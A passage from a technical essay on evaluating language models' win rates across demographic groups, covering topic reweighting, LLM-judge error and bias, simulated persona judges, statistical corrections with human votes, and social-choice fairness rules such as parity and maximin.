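Magistral's popularity with younger people could have several causes. It ranked second in HUMAINE for how smoothly the conversation went but seventh for task performance. Younger people may care more about a smooth conversation, or they may have asked about topics where smoothness mattered more. They may also write in a way that draws livelier replies from the model.

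Groups use language models for different things. The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that age is the most consistent predictor of how regular users use them. Older adults are less likely to use them for planning or emotional support, and men are less likely than women to seek emotional support. In PRISM, 11 percent of the tested links between personal characteristics and topics were statistically significant, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance, after accounting for the kind of conversation participants had been asked to start. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel.

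If older participants in HUMAINE asked more of the easy, objective questions that tend to end in ties, that could explain why tie rates differed by age.

One remedy is reweighting, which estimates what each group's win rate would be if all groups asked the same mix of questions. Take two invented groups whose members ask only about health and creative writing:

| Topic | Younger group: share of prompts | Younger group: win rate | Older group: share of prompts | Older group: win rate |
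|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Creative writing | 80% | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| All prompts | 100% | 49% | 100% | 62% |

The overall gap is 13 points. If half of each group's prompts were about health, the win rates would be 55 and 60 percent, so 8 of the 13 points come from differences in the groups' mix of topics. The remaining 5 come from different tastes, or from differences in prompts and answers within each topic.

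The result can depend on which mix of topics the researchers choose. Suppose the model won 60 percent of health comparisons and 55 percent of creative ones in the younger group, and 75 percent and 45 percent in the older group. Its overall win rate would be 5 points higher among older people if the researchers applied the older group's mix of topics to both groups, but 5 points lower if they applied the younger group's.

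Reweighting also reduces precision. If the younger group supplies 1,000 comparisons and 200 are about health, weighting the topics equally makes the estimate only as precise as one from about 640 unweighted comparisons. If only 50 are about health, that number falls to 190. HUMAINE has little data to lose. Health, its most common subject, made up 12.9 percent of conversations, or 240 to 340 comparisons per stratum, which is less than one for each pair of models.

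Narrower topics would make the groups' questions more alike but leave fewer votes in each topic. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorted LMArena's votes by subject and found that using more clusters gave more specific topics but wider margins of error. Researchers can't match identical prompts in such data because the same prompt almost never recurs across pairs of models, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes.

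*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a voter's profession helps to predict which model wins. It analyzed about 108,000 comparisons from Scale AI's Showdown, where people vote during their own conversations. The test statistic was 393 without controlling for broad topic and 305 after controlling for it. If profession made no difference, the statistic would average 209 in both cases, so the excess over that average fell from 184 to 96. By this rough measure, broad topics account for nearly half of the effect of profession.

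Gu and colleagues conclude that profession affects preferences beyond topic. This holds for the topic categories they used, but the remaining effect could still come largely from differences in the questions rather than different tastes among doctors and patients. Among health prompts, health professionals asked more about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while others asked more about exercise and sleep. Of the prompts healthcare professionals wrote in their own field, 61 percent were highly difficult.

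Removing the effect of topics isn't always right for a fairness claim. If older people ask more about health and the model is worse at health than its rival, switching to it would be worse for them, even if everyone judges answers the same way. The unadjusted win rate is then the better guide to how the switch would affect them, while the reweighted one helps the developer find out why, so both are worth reporting.

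### Giving every group the same prompts

Researchers can also show everyone the same prompts and answers. Any gap in win rates between groups that is larger than chance must then come from the judges, either from their tastes or from how sharply and decisively they choose. In LMArena's votes by language, gaps can also come from the prompts and answers, because speakers of different languages ask different questions and read different answers.

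In the Stanford-based study behind the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. The researchers set the topics, so this agreement can't result from the two parties asking about different things. But the participants were judging slant, and people who agree that an answer leans left can still disagree about whether they want it.

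*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied values by surveying 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India with a fixed set of 60 everyday prompts, professionally translated. For each prompt, participants chose between three answers that expressed different values and a fourth from a Llama model. People within each country varied widely, for instance in whether they preferred secular or traditional answers, but the English answers of the 21 models tested nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Those answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

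This uniformity can hide differences between groups. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way contained at least one traditional answer. Suppose that 15 percent of comparisons offer a choice between a traditional and a secular answer, and that one group picks the traditional answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent. The gap between the groups is 60 points on those comparisons, but if both groups split evenly on the rest, it is only 9 points overall. If no model gives the answers a group wants, all the win rates in that group could be near 50 percent.

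Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It includes prompts written by the researchers and by the participants. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas only one person judged each prompt in PRISM. Ten people are too few to compare groups on a single prompt, but researchers can average over many prompts.

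Answers written to differ help researchers discover people's tastes, but they don't reliably show what happens in ordinary use, when models answer as they normally would. Fixed prompts have a similar drawback, because researchers choose the questions and may leave out those on which a model fails a particular group. Participants also judge answers to questions they didn't ask, and may not notice that advice about a medication or a visa would be useless to someone who needed it.

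Researchers can recover some of this by having each group judge both its own prompts and the other group's. In the example with health and creative writing, if groups differed only in their topics and tastes, the win rates would be:

| Who wrote the prompts | Younger judges | Older judges |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 49% | 54% |
| Older people | 57% | 62% |

Changing the judges accounts for 5 points of the original 13-point gap, and changing the prompts accounts for the other 8. Unlike reweighting, this method doesn't require sorting prompts into topics, so it also captures differences in difficulty and wording. For a single pair of models, detecting the 5-point difference between judges would take about 1,570 comparisons from each age group, split between the two sets of prompts.

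## Language models as judges for different groups

Collecting thousands of human comparisons from every group is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model choose between the answers instead. The model sometimes misjudges what people in a group would prefer, and if it does this more often for one group than another, it can create a gap between their win rates or hide one.

### How a judge's errors change a win rate

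Suppose the judge's verdict matches the preference of a person in the group with probability $a$, whichever model that person prefers. If the new model's true win rate in the group is $w$, the judge will report

$$r=aw+(1-a)(1-w)$$

The first term counts the wins that the judge gets right, and the second counts the losses that it mistakes for wins. Here are two pairs of invented groups:

| | True win rate | Judge's accuracy | Reported win rate |
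|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, group A | 65% | 90% | 62% |
| First pair, group B | 65% | 65% | 54.5% |
| Second pair, group A | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| Second pair, group B | 55% | 90% | 54% |

In the first pair, the groups like the new model equally, but the judge's win rates for them differ by 7.5 points. In the second, the judge's win rates show no gap, although the true gap is 5 points.

Errors like these pull every win rate toward 50 percent. The formula can also be written as $r-\tfrac12=(2a-1)(w-\tfrac12)$, so a judge with 90 percent accuracy preserves 80 percent of the distance from 50, and a judge with 65 percent accuracy preserves only 30 percent. A judge that guesses will report 50 percent whatever the group thinks, which a reader could mistake for indifference. But if the judge does better than guessing, the reported win rate still shows which model the group prefers, given enough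 comparisons.

This is no longer true if the errors favor one model. Let $s$ be the chance that the judge picks the new model when the person prefers it, and $t$ the chance that it picks the reference when the person prefers that. The judge then reports

$$r=sw+(1-t)(1-w)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. In its main example, the judge makes one kind of mistake 10 percent of the time and the other 30 percent of the time. With the same error rates in a pairwise comparison ($s=0.9$ and $t=0.7$), a true win rate of 45 percent would be measured as 57 percent, so a group that prefers the reference would seem to prefer the new model.

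A judge can also be equally accurate for two groups with the same true win rate and still produce different win rates for them. If a second group also has a true win rate of 45 percent, but $s$ and $t$ are both 0.8, its reported win rate is 47 percent. The judge's accuracy is about 80 percent in both groups, but the reported win rates are 10 points apart.

If $s$ and $t$ are the same in every group, the judge ranks the groups correctly, but the gap between them shrinks to $s+t-1$ of its true size, which is 60 percent in Lee and colleagues' example. Suppose the new model writes longer answers, which 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another prefer. The judge in that example would give the new model win rates of 66 and 54 percent. The first group's rate is still higher, but most of the second group now appears to prefer the new model when only 40 percent does.

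### How often judges agree with people

*DSArena* (2026) collected human votes on reports by AI data-science agents and had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 of the same comparisons. The models agreed with the human votes 66 to 67 percent of the time. If a judge this accurate were equally likely to err whichever report the voter preferred, it would shrink a 10-point gap in win rate between groups to about 3 points.

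These figures are less poor than they look, because people also disagree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants compared written arguments, and any two of them agreed only 56 percent of the time. The model judge matched the majority 72 percent of the time, and it usually agreed with the other participants at least as well as an individual participant did. If the same share of people favored one answer in every pair, 56 percent agreement would mean a split of about 67 to 33, and a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen person only about 67 percent of the time.

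Such a judge would exaggerate win rates instead of pulling them toward 50 percent. If 67 percent of a group preferred the new model on every prompt, the judge would pick it every time, for a win rate of 100 percent. In the second formula, this judge has $s=1$ and $t=0$. No judge that sees only the prompt and the answers could predict individual votes better, but its win rate would not show that a third of the group disagrees.

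The clearest evidence that judges' accuracy differs between groups comes from comparing languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 11,478 questions from a general-knowledge test in 15 languages and paired each correct answer with a wrong one. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, to pick the better answer. The models were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. They did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, although there is more Chinese and Japanese text to learn from. In Swahili and Yoruba, two of the open models did little better than guessing.

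This experiment tested only whether the judges recognized correct exam answers, and judging what users would prefer involves more than that. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Requests for advice are probably more like the subjects with large gaps, so the problem may be at least as serious for them. If a judge's choices in Yoruba are close to random, almost any model would have a win rate of about 50 percent among Yoruba speakers.

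Zhou and colleagues also paired English answers with answers in other languages. When the question was in English, the judges mostly favored the English answer, despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favored the English answer, while others favored the answer in the question's language. If one of two models sometimes answers a Swahili question in English, the judge's language bias may therefore decide the comparison.

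For groups defined by religion, ethnicity or age, the best evidence comes from reward models. A reward model can serve as a judge if the answer with the higher score wins. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models with the ratings in PRISM, the collection of conversations from 75 countries. For each personal characteristic, they subtracted a model's lowest rate of agreement with any group from its highest. The next table gives the range of these differences across the models and the number of models whose agreement varied significantly between groups.

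| Characteristic | Largest gap in agreement, in points | Models with significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The gaps for religion are probably exaggerated. PRISM's participants belonged to many religious groups, some of them small, and with so many uncertain figures, chance alone would produce a large gap between the highest and lowest. One model's 10.1-point gap was not statistically significant. The differences by ethnicity and location are smaller but better established. Even these may not come entirely from the reward models, because participants wrote their own prompts and some groups may have rated answers less consistently.

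Gaps of this size have a modest effect on measured win rates if the errors are symmetric. If a judge is 70 percent accurate for one group and 60 percent accurate for another, a true win rate of 60 percent in both groups would be measured as 54 and 52 percent. A true win rate of 80 percent in both would be measured as 62 and 56 percent.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They had language models answer controversial questions as members of different groups, then trained the reward models to score those answers more equally. This reduced one model's average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its score on a standard set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9 to 73.9. A judge trained this way may treat groups more equally partly because it is less accurate for some of them.

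Some unfairness in reward models has no effect on win rates. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025), eight reward models scored abstracts by experts in eight academic fields, and every model's average scores differed significantly between most pairs of fields. If a model scores every economics answer too low by the same amount, the error cancels out when two economics answers are compared. But it could cause MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group with the lowest average reward, to train for the wrong group.

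### Answers that judges favor

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared answers to 194 prompts, reading every pair in both orders. In 55.4 percent of cases, the judge picked a different winner when the order changed. Random inconsistency alone can't explain a rate this high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$, independently each time, changes its choice with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50 percent. Some of the judges must have been influenced by the position of the answers. Gemma 2 changed its choice most often, in 78.8 percent of cases.

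The models in that study date from 2024, and newer language models have little position bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of answers for seven language models. For the five released in 2026, the swap changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For the two older models, it changed 37 and 21. Position bias remains in typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The swap changed 8 verdicts in 100 for one of the best of these and 24 for the worst.

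Judging each pair in both orders keeps position bias from favoring either model. But if the two verdicts disagree, researchers usually record a tie, which pulls the win rate toward 50 percent. This would most affect groups whose comparisons are difficult to judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that in most of their tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30 percent of verdicts when a typed decision model had given the winner a probability below 60 percent, but only 3 percent when that probability had been above 90 percent. They didn't test user groups, but their result suggests that bias will change more verdicts in languages and subjects where the judge is less confident.

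A judge may also favor answers from related models. This is hard to measure fairly, because a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore checked whether each model family's answers received more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. The extra support ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. It was no smaller after they adjusted for human opinions of the answers.

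Familiarity is one likely reason that judges favor answers from their own model family. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own family as in other answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect of family by 61 percent, though judges might also favor familiar text for reasons other than its familiarity.

Studies of whether models favor their own answers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored its own answers higher than human ratings of their quality would justify. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it rated its own answers 38 percent lower than the other judges did. The two studies used different prompts and compared GPT-4o's scores with different standards, human ratings in the first and other judges' ratings in the second.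 Those judges may have overrated GPT-4o's answers, so GPT-4o could have rated them lower than the judges did and still higher than human ratings would justify.

If a judge adds the same 6.7 points to a model's win rate in every group, the gaps between groups don't change, but a true win rate of 45 percent becomes 51.7 percent. Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing a judge unrelated to either model.

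Judges' preferences about style are harder to avoid, because user groups have style preferences too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons that researchers made between answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' choices, but judges based on Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers. Telling the judges to disregard length changed at most 3 percent of their decisions.

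The direction of the bias also changes between generations of models. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, rewarded padding, while all five newer models penalized it. The newer models still reacted to emotional tone, and they shifted toward penalizing invented citations, which may be justified. If a developer switches from an older judge to a newer one, groups that like long answers could appear to be served less well even though neither the answers nor people's tastes have changed.

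Formatting may have a similar effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose answers with headings and bullet points more often than human readers did. The human readers chose them 57 percent of the time, but that figure came from two people and 30 pairs, with a margin of about 13 points either way.

The most extreme disagreement between a judge and people appears in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), where seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering and the other from an older or less specialized model. The students gave the reasoning models 55.2 percent of their overall votes. An automated judge, which combined several language models and scored each story on five qualities, preferred the reasoning model in 59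 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3 percent.

Even a good judge could produce part of this difference if readers on average liked the reasoning model's story slightly more in every pair. That explanation fits GPT-5 and GPT-4o, where readers leaned toward GPT-5, the reasoning model. It fits the two DeepSeek models badly, because readers gave the reasoning model only 42.9 percent of the votes, while the judge preferred it in 95 percent of the pairs. With 20 pairs and seven readers, the true human figure could be 50 percent and the measured one lower by chance, but it is much less likely that readers really agreed with the judge.

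Researchers had checked this judge against human ratings of older stories and found a respectable correlation of 0.64. Those stories varied much more in quality, which made them easier to tell apart. A judge that can separate good stories from bad ones may be of little use when two good stories appeal to different readers. One student chose the reasoning models 36.7 percent of the time and another chose them 80 percent of the time. If these two students had represented two groups of users, the judge's win rate for the reasoning models would have been 98.3 percent for both groups, hiding the 43-point gap between them.

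### Judges told to answer as a member of a group

A language model judge that gives one verdict per comparison can't reproduce disagreement between groups over which answer is better. Researchers therefore sometimes describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. A typical prompt, from *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), lists the person's country, race, gender, age, education, income and religion, followed by the question. For a group win rate, the question would be which of two answers is better.

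Other prompts describe a preference instead of a person, as in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment. A model told to prefer concise answers mainly has to identify which answer is more concise. This tests whether training changed the answers as intended, but real people who like concise answers also care about other things.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether descriptions of people make judges more accurate. They gave 23 open models thousands of tweets, Reddit comments and work emails, and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how intimate, offensive or polite each was. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the five ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known. They scored the similarity from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for a perfect match.

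Models that were not assigned an identity still represented some groups better than others, and came closest to White and college-educated people. Their average similarity to White raters was 0.089 higher than to Black raters among models without instruction training, and 0.047 higher among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity hardly differed between men and women.

Adding a description made little difference on average to the models trained to follow instructions, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. The descriptions moved the models' judgments closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially when the models rated offensiveness. Descriptions that combined two characteristics made this worse, and the larger models had the same problem.

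One Reddit comment in the study shows how describing a rater to the model can go wrong. The comment was an angry remark about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, assigned 84 percent probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the upper half of the scale. Four people are too few to establish what women think of the comment, but the model's answer reflected little of the disagreement among them.

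A simulated group member who always gives the majority's answer exaggerates win rates, as does a judge that always picks the more popular answer. Repeating the simulation doesn't help if the model gives the same answer each time.

Simulated groups can also be too similar to each other. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested models that answered surveys in place of real respondents. Given people's demographic records, the models preserved group differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed group differences in their attitudes. This distortion was greatest for religious and ethnic groups. The simulated differences also depended more on the demographic label than on the rest of the person's record, as one would expect if the models relied on stereotypes. Preferences between chatbot answers are probably more like attitudes than circumstances, so simulated groups may show a smaller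 gap in win rates than real ones would.

A study of simulated Korean citizens, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), found errors in both the size and the direction of differences. Across demographic groups, the simulated answers missed the actual survey results by an average of 29 percentage points. On the question that most divided the simulated citizens, which was about environmental policy, their answers put pairs of groups in the right order in only 10 of 22 comparisons. Simulated people aged 60 and over were the least supportive of one option, at 32 percent. In the real survey, 53 percent of that age group supported it, compared with 49 percent of people aged 19 to 29.

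The best models do considerably better in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated how groups in European countries had answered recent opinion surveys. The study examined 382 cases in which a group differed from its country as a whole by more than sampling noise. The Claude models got the direction of the difference right 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting an estimate equal to the national figure as half right. A model built for this task reached 84 percent, and a conventional statistical model based on demographics reached 77 percent.

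These results conflict less than they seem to. The European study asked for percentages and used newer models, while the Korean one had the model play individual citizens. Researchers who want a group win rate could likewise ask a judge what share of the group would prefer each answer, which at least allows the judge's output to reflect disagreement within the group. None of these studies tested this on comparisons between chatbot answers. Even a judge that gets the direction of a group's preference right 80 percent of the time would be wrong about one group in five, and researchers would need real votes to identify the groups it got wrong.

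### Correcting a judge with human votes

One way to reduce bias without human votes is to use several judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues adjust each judge's ratings toward the judges' average, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They acknowledge that this can't remove a bias that most of the judges share. For example, if every judge's ratings best match the preferences of White, college-educated people, averaging them won't correct that.

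More verdicts from the same judge don't correct its bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calculated 90 percent confidence intervals for win rates from the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. When the judge was substantially biased, the intervals missed the true win rate every time, and more verdicts would only have made them narrower.

The remaining option is to have people from each group judge some of the same comparisons. Misclassification correction, a method from medical testing, uses these votes to estimate $s$ and $t$ and then reverses the formula for judge error:

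$$w=\frac{r+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

For the judge with $s=0.9$ and $t=0.7$ that reported 57 percent, this gives $(0.57+0.7-1)/0.6=0.45$, the true win rate.

Researchers have to estimate $s$ and $t$ separately in each group. In the first pair of groups in this section, the true win rate was 65 percent in both, and the judge was 90 percent accurate for one and 65 percent for the other. If researchers pooled the human votes, they would find an average accuracy of 77.5 percent and use it to correct both figures. The correction would change the reported win rates from 62 and 54.5 percent to 72 and 58 percent, nearly doubling the gap between the groups even though their true win rates are equal.

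The method also needs many human votes when the true win rate is near 50 percent. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the true rate in that example is close to zero. With the same judge and a true win rate of 45 percent, an interval that narrow would require about 700 human votes. Researchers could get the same precision from 380 human votes alone. For win rates near 50 percent, the correction saves votes only if the judge agrees with more than about 85 percent of human votes, and the judges in *DSArena* agreed with 67 percent at most.

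Researchers could still save votes by using the same estimates of $s$ and $t$ for many versions of a model. This assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every version. If a new version writes longer answers or comes from the judge's model family, the old estimates may no longer apply.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's win rate over a large number of comparisons, then adds people's win rate minus the judge's on the sample that both have judged. Suppose a model wins 57 percent of 5,000 comparisons according to the judge. On 400 others, it wins 58 percent according to the judge and 46 percent according to people in the group. The corrected win rate is $57+(46-58)=45$ percent.

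A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict human votes poorly, so a bad judge does little harm. The next table shows how many human votes it needs in each group to detect a 5-point gap between two groups, if win rates are near 50 percent, the judge's errors are symmetric and its verdicts are unlimited:

| Share of human votes the judge matches | Human votes needed in each group |
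|---|---|
| No judge | 1,570 |
| 67% | 1,390 |
| 80% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 570 |

A judge as accurate as those in *DSArena* would therefore save only about an eighth of the human votes.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the people and prompts in the human sample to be typical of the group. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows how a related method, which converts a judge's numerical scores into expected human ones, can fail when the sample is not typical. The method's intervals were nine times narrower than those from misclassification correction. But about 51 percent of human labels in the full data were positive, and the method's estimate was 14 points too low when that share was 30 percent in the sample and 14 points too high when it was 70 percent. Misclassification correction was almost unaffected. If researchers learned such a conversion from a large group and applied it to a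 small one, the small group's estimated win rate would move toward the large group's, hiding part of the gap.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a newer method that adjusts a judge's confidence to be approximately right on average within many overlapping sets of comparisons, including sets nobody defined in advance. This can remove a bias toward longer answers, for example, without a separate correction for each topic. The method can't by itself resolve a disagreement between groups of users. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another prefer the same answer, no single probability is right for both, so the correction would have to account for which group a user belongs to.

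Using a judge saves the most human votes in groups for which it is already accurate. In the first pair of groups, a researcher looking for a 5-point gap would need about 570 human votes from the group for which the judge is 90 percent accurate and about 1,430 from the other. The group that needs more votes may well be a minority whose members are harder to recruit.

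## Fairness rules applied to group win rates

Even a developer who knew every group's true win rate would need a rule for deciding whether a model is fair. One common rule requires a win rate above 50 percent in every group, another requires equal win rates across groups, and a third requires the lowest group win rate to be as high as possible. A developer can apply any of these rules by treating each comparison as a vote. Drawing conclusions about benefit requires further assumptions, and how much the developer must assume depends on the rule.

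### What a fairness rule has to compare

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning people's rankings of options into one ranking for society can meet all four of these conditions. The method must work for every possible set of rankings. If everybody prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too. Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking may always decide the result.

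Such methods have no information about who is worse off or who gains more. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that a rule could use this information. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) describes how economists work out what information each rule needs. They change the utility numbers in ways that leave the available information unchanged, and check whether the rule still gives the same answer.

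Take two groups with these levels:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6 | 3 |
| Model M | 7 | 5 |
| Model N | 9 | 4 |

The next table shows which model comes out ahead when group B's numbers are on different scales:

| Group B's numbers | Preferred to the reference by both groups | Largest total gain | Highest worst level (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | M and N | N | M |
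| Plus 10 | M and N | N | N |
| Times 3 | M and N | M | N |

Adding 10 to one group's numbers doesn't change the gains, but it changes which group is worse off, so it reverses the maximin verdict. Tripling group B's numbers makes its gains larger relative to group A's, so it reverses the verdict on total gain as well. Neither change affects unanimity. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) gives the general rule that maximin requires comparable levels, a sum of gains requires comparable units, and unanimity requires neither. Maximin doesn't require comparable units because it depends only on the order of the levels.

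People in group B would make the same choices in all three rows if their choice sensitivity were a third as large in the last one, so no number of comparisons could show which row is true. Sen (1999) made the same point about elections in his Nobel lecture, since they provide no direct way to compare different people's well-being. He had also proved that Arrow's result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is measured on a private scale. A group's log-odds of preferring a model are on such a scale unless we know the group's choice sensitivity.

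Blackorby and Bossert think the most promising way around Arrow's theorem is to use better information about well-being. Another way is to let society's ranking of two options also depend on other options, as a Bradley–Terry fit to many models does. Baccelli argues that this second way also brings in comparisons between people. For example, a researcher who sets each group's worst model to 0 and its best to 1 assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to every group.

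### Three rules for group win rates

The table summarizes how the rules work under each reading:

| Rule | If win rates are votes | Extra assumption for benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Every group above 50 percent | Most comparisons in each group favor the new model | Gains and losses within each group are similar or symmetrically spread |
| Equal win rates | The same share of comparisons goes against the new model in every group | Equal choice sensitivity, for equal gains; a reference that also serves all groups equally, for equal levels |
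| Highest worst-group win rate | The group that rejects the new model most often rejects it as seldom as possible | The lowest win rate marks the smallest gain; a reference that serves all groups equally, for levels |

The first rule is unanimity among groups, which a model passes if every group prefers it to the reference. This requires no comparisons between groups, but it does require comparisons between people within each group, because a majority may gain a little while a minority loses a lot. The rule also leaves much undecided. Models M and N both pass, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If one group prefers the reference, it gives no way to decide whether the other groups' gains justify that group's loss.

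With many groups, a good model can also fail by chance. Suppose a model truly wins 52 percent of comparisons in each of ten groups, and researchers collect 400 comparisons per group. The measured win rate will exceed 50 percent in all ten groups only about 9 percent of the time. With a true win rate of 55 percent, it will do so about 79 percent of the time.

Parity, the requirement that win rates be equal across groups, is a strange thing to ask of a vote, since nobody expects a winning candidate to get the same share in every district. An exact copy of the reference model would meet the requirement, with a win rate of 50 percent in every group. Parity also favors a model that wins 55 percent of comparisons in both groups over one that wins 70 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, although both groups would probably prefer the second model. Parity is more appealing as a demand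 for equal gains or equal levels, but win rates support those readings least.

Raising the worst-group win rate is more sensible than parity as a voting rule because it protects groups from being outvoted by a wide margin. Its extra assumption is also weaker, since it requires only a ranking of the groups' gains. Sen argued that rough comparisons are often enough. For example, we can judge without an exact scale of happiness that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

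The same reasoning can settle some comparisons between groups. Suppose researchers assume that no group is more than twice as sensitive as another, and that the members of each group gain by similar amounts. If group A's win rate is 52 percent and group B's is 75 percent, the log-odds are 0.08 and 1.10. Group A could have gained more only if group B were at least about 14 times as sensitive, so group A gained less. If the win rates are 58 and 62 percent, the log-odds are 0.32 and 0.49. A sensitivity ratio of just over 1.5, which the assumption allows, would reverse the order, so the researchers cannot tell which group gained less. Even when they can tell, they know only the order of the gains, whereas maximin in Sen's framework compares levels.

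### Reasons to treat win rates as votes

The voting reading is attractive mainly because it needs no common scale. It also lets each group judge for itself what a good answer is. A developer who scores benefit directly has to decide, for example, how much weight to give accuracy relative to warmth, and may impose one group's priorities on everyone.

Counting votes also discourages exaggeration. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study methods that settle each request based only on which answer each person prefers, and in which more support for an answer never counts against it. They prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a method. One such method picks a person at random for each request and gives the answer that person would choose.

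They also show that if most people slightly prefer one answer and a few strongly prefer the other, picking a person at random usually favors the majority's answer, and the loss of total welfare has no upper limit. However, in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that preferences didn't follow this extreme pattern and that the loss was limited.

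That reassurance depends on the welfare measure, which infers people's utilities from their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula with the same sensitivity for everybody. A person who chooses more consistently therefore counts as caring more. If the people with the most at stake choose inconsistently, perhaps because the subject is unfamiliar, the method will underestimate what they lose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximizing total welfare while keeping everyone above a floor. If the floor is how well off each person would be under a random choice between the two answers, it compares people only with themselves. Maximizing the total requires units of welfare that are comparable across people, and setting a common floor as high as possible requires comparable levels. Standard preference training and the method that maximized total welfare both left some of the 2,387 people who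 had judged chatbot answers below the random-choice level. Floors protected them but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

Sen considered voting natural for elections, referendums and committee decisions but unsuitable for judging social welfare, because votes don't support comparisons of well-being and people who don't vote have no direct influence. Computing win rates by group partly answers the second objection, because a group's rate doesn't depend on how many of its members took part. But members who didn't take part, such as older people who find chatbots too difficult to try, still have no direct influence.

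He also warned that people who have long been deprived may adjust their desires and take pleasure in small improvements. Similarly, someone used to clumsy answers in their own language may consistently prefer a slightly less clumsy one, which would produce a high win rate for a small benefit.

### Maximal and robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues developed the most thorough method for applying a voting rule to groups. Their first step is to convert the votes on each pair of models into a margin:

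$$M_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}-w_{ji}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$. A win rate of 80 percent gives a margin of 0.6, and an even split gives 0. The margins for all pairs form a matrix that preserves the size of each majority. The common practice of training only on the majority's choice discards this information. Halpern and colleagues note that this practice amounts to ranking answers by how many majority contests they win.

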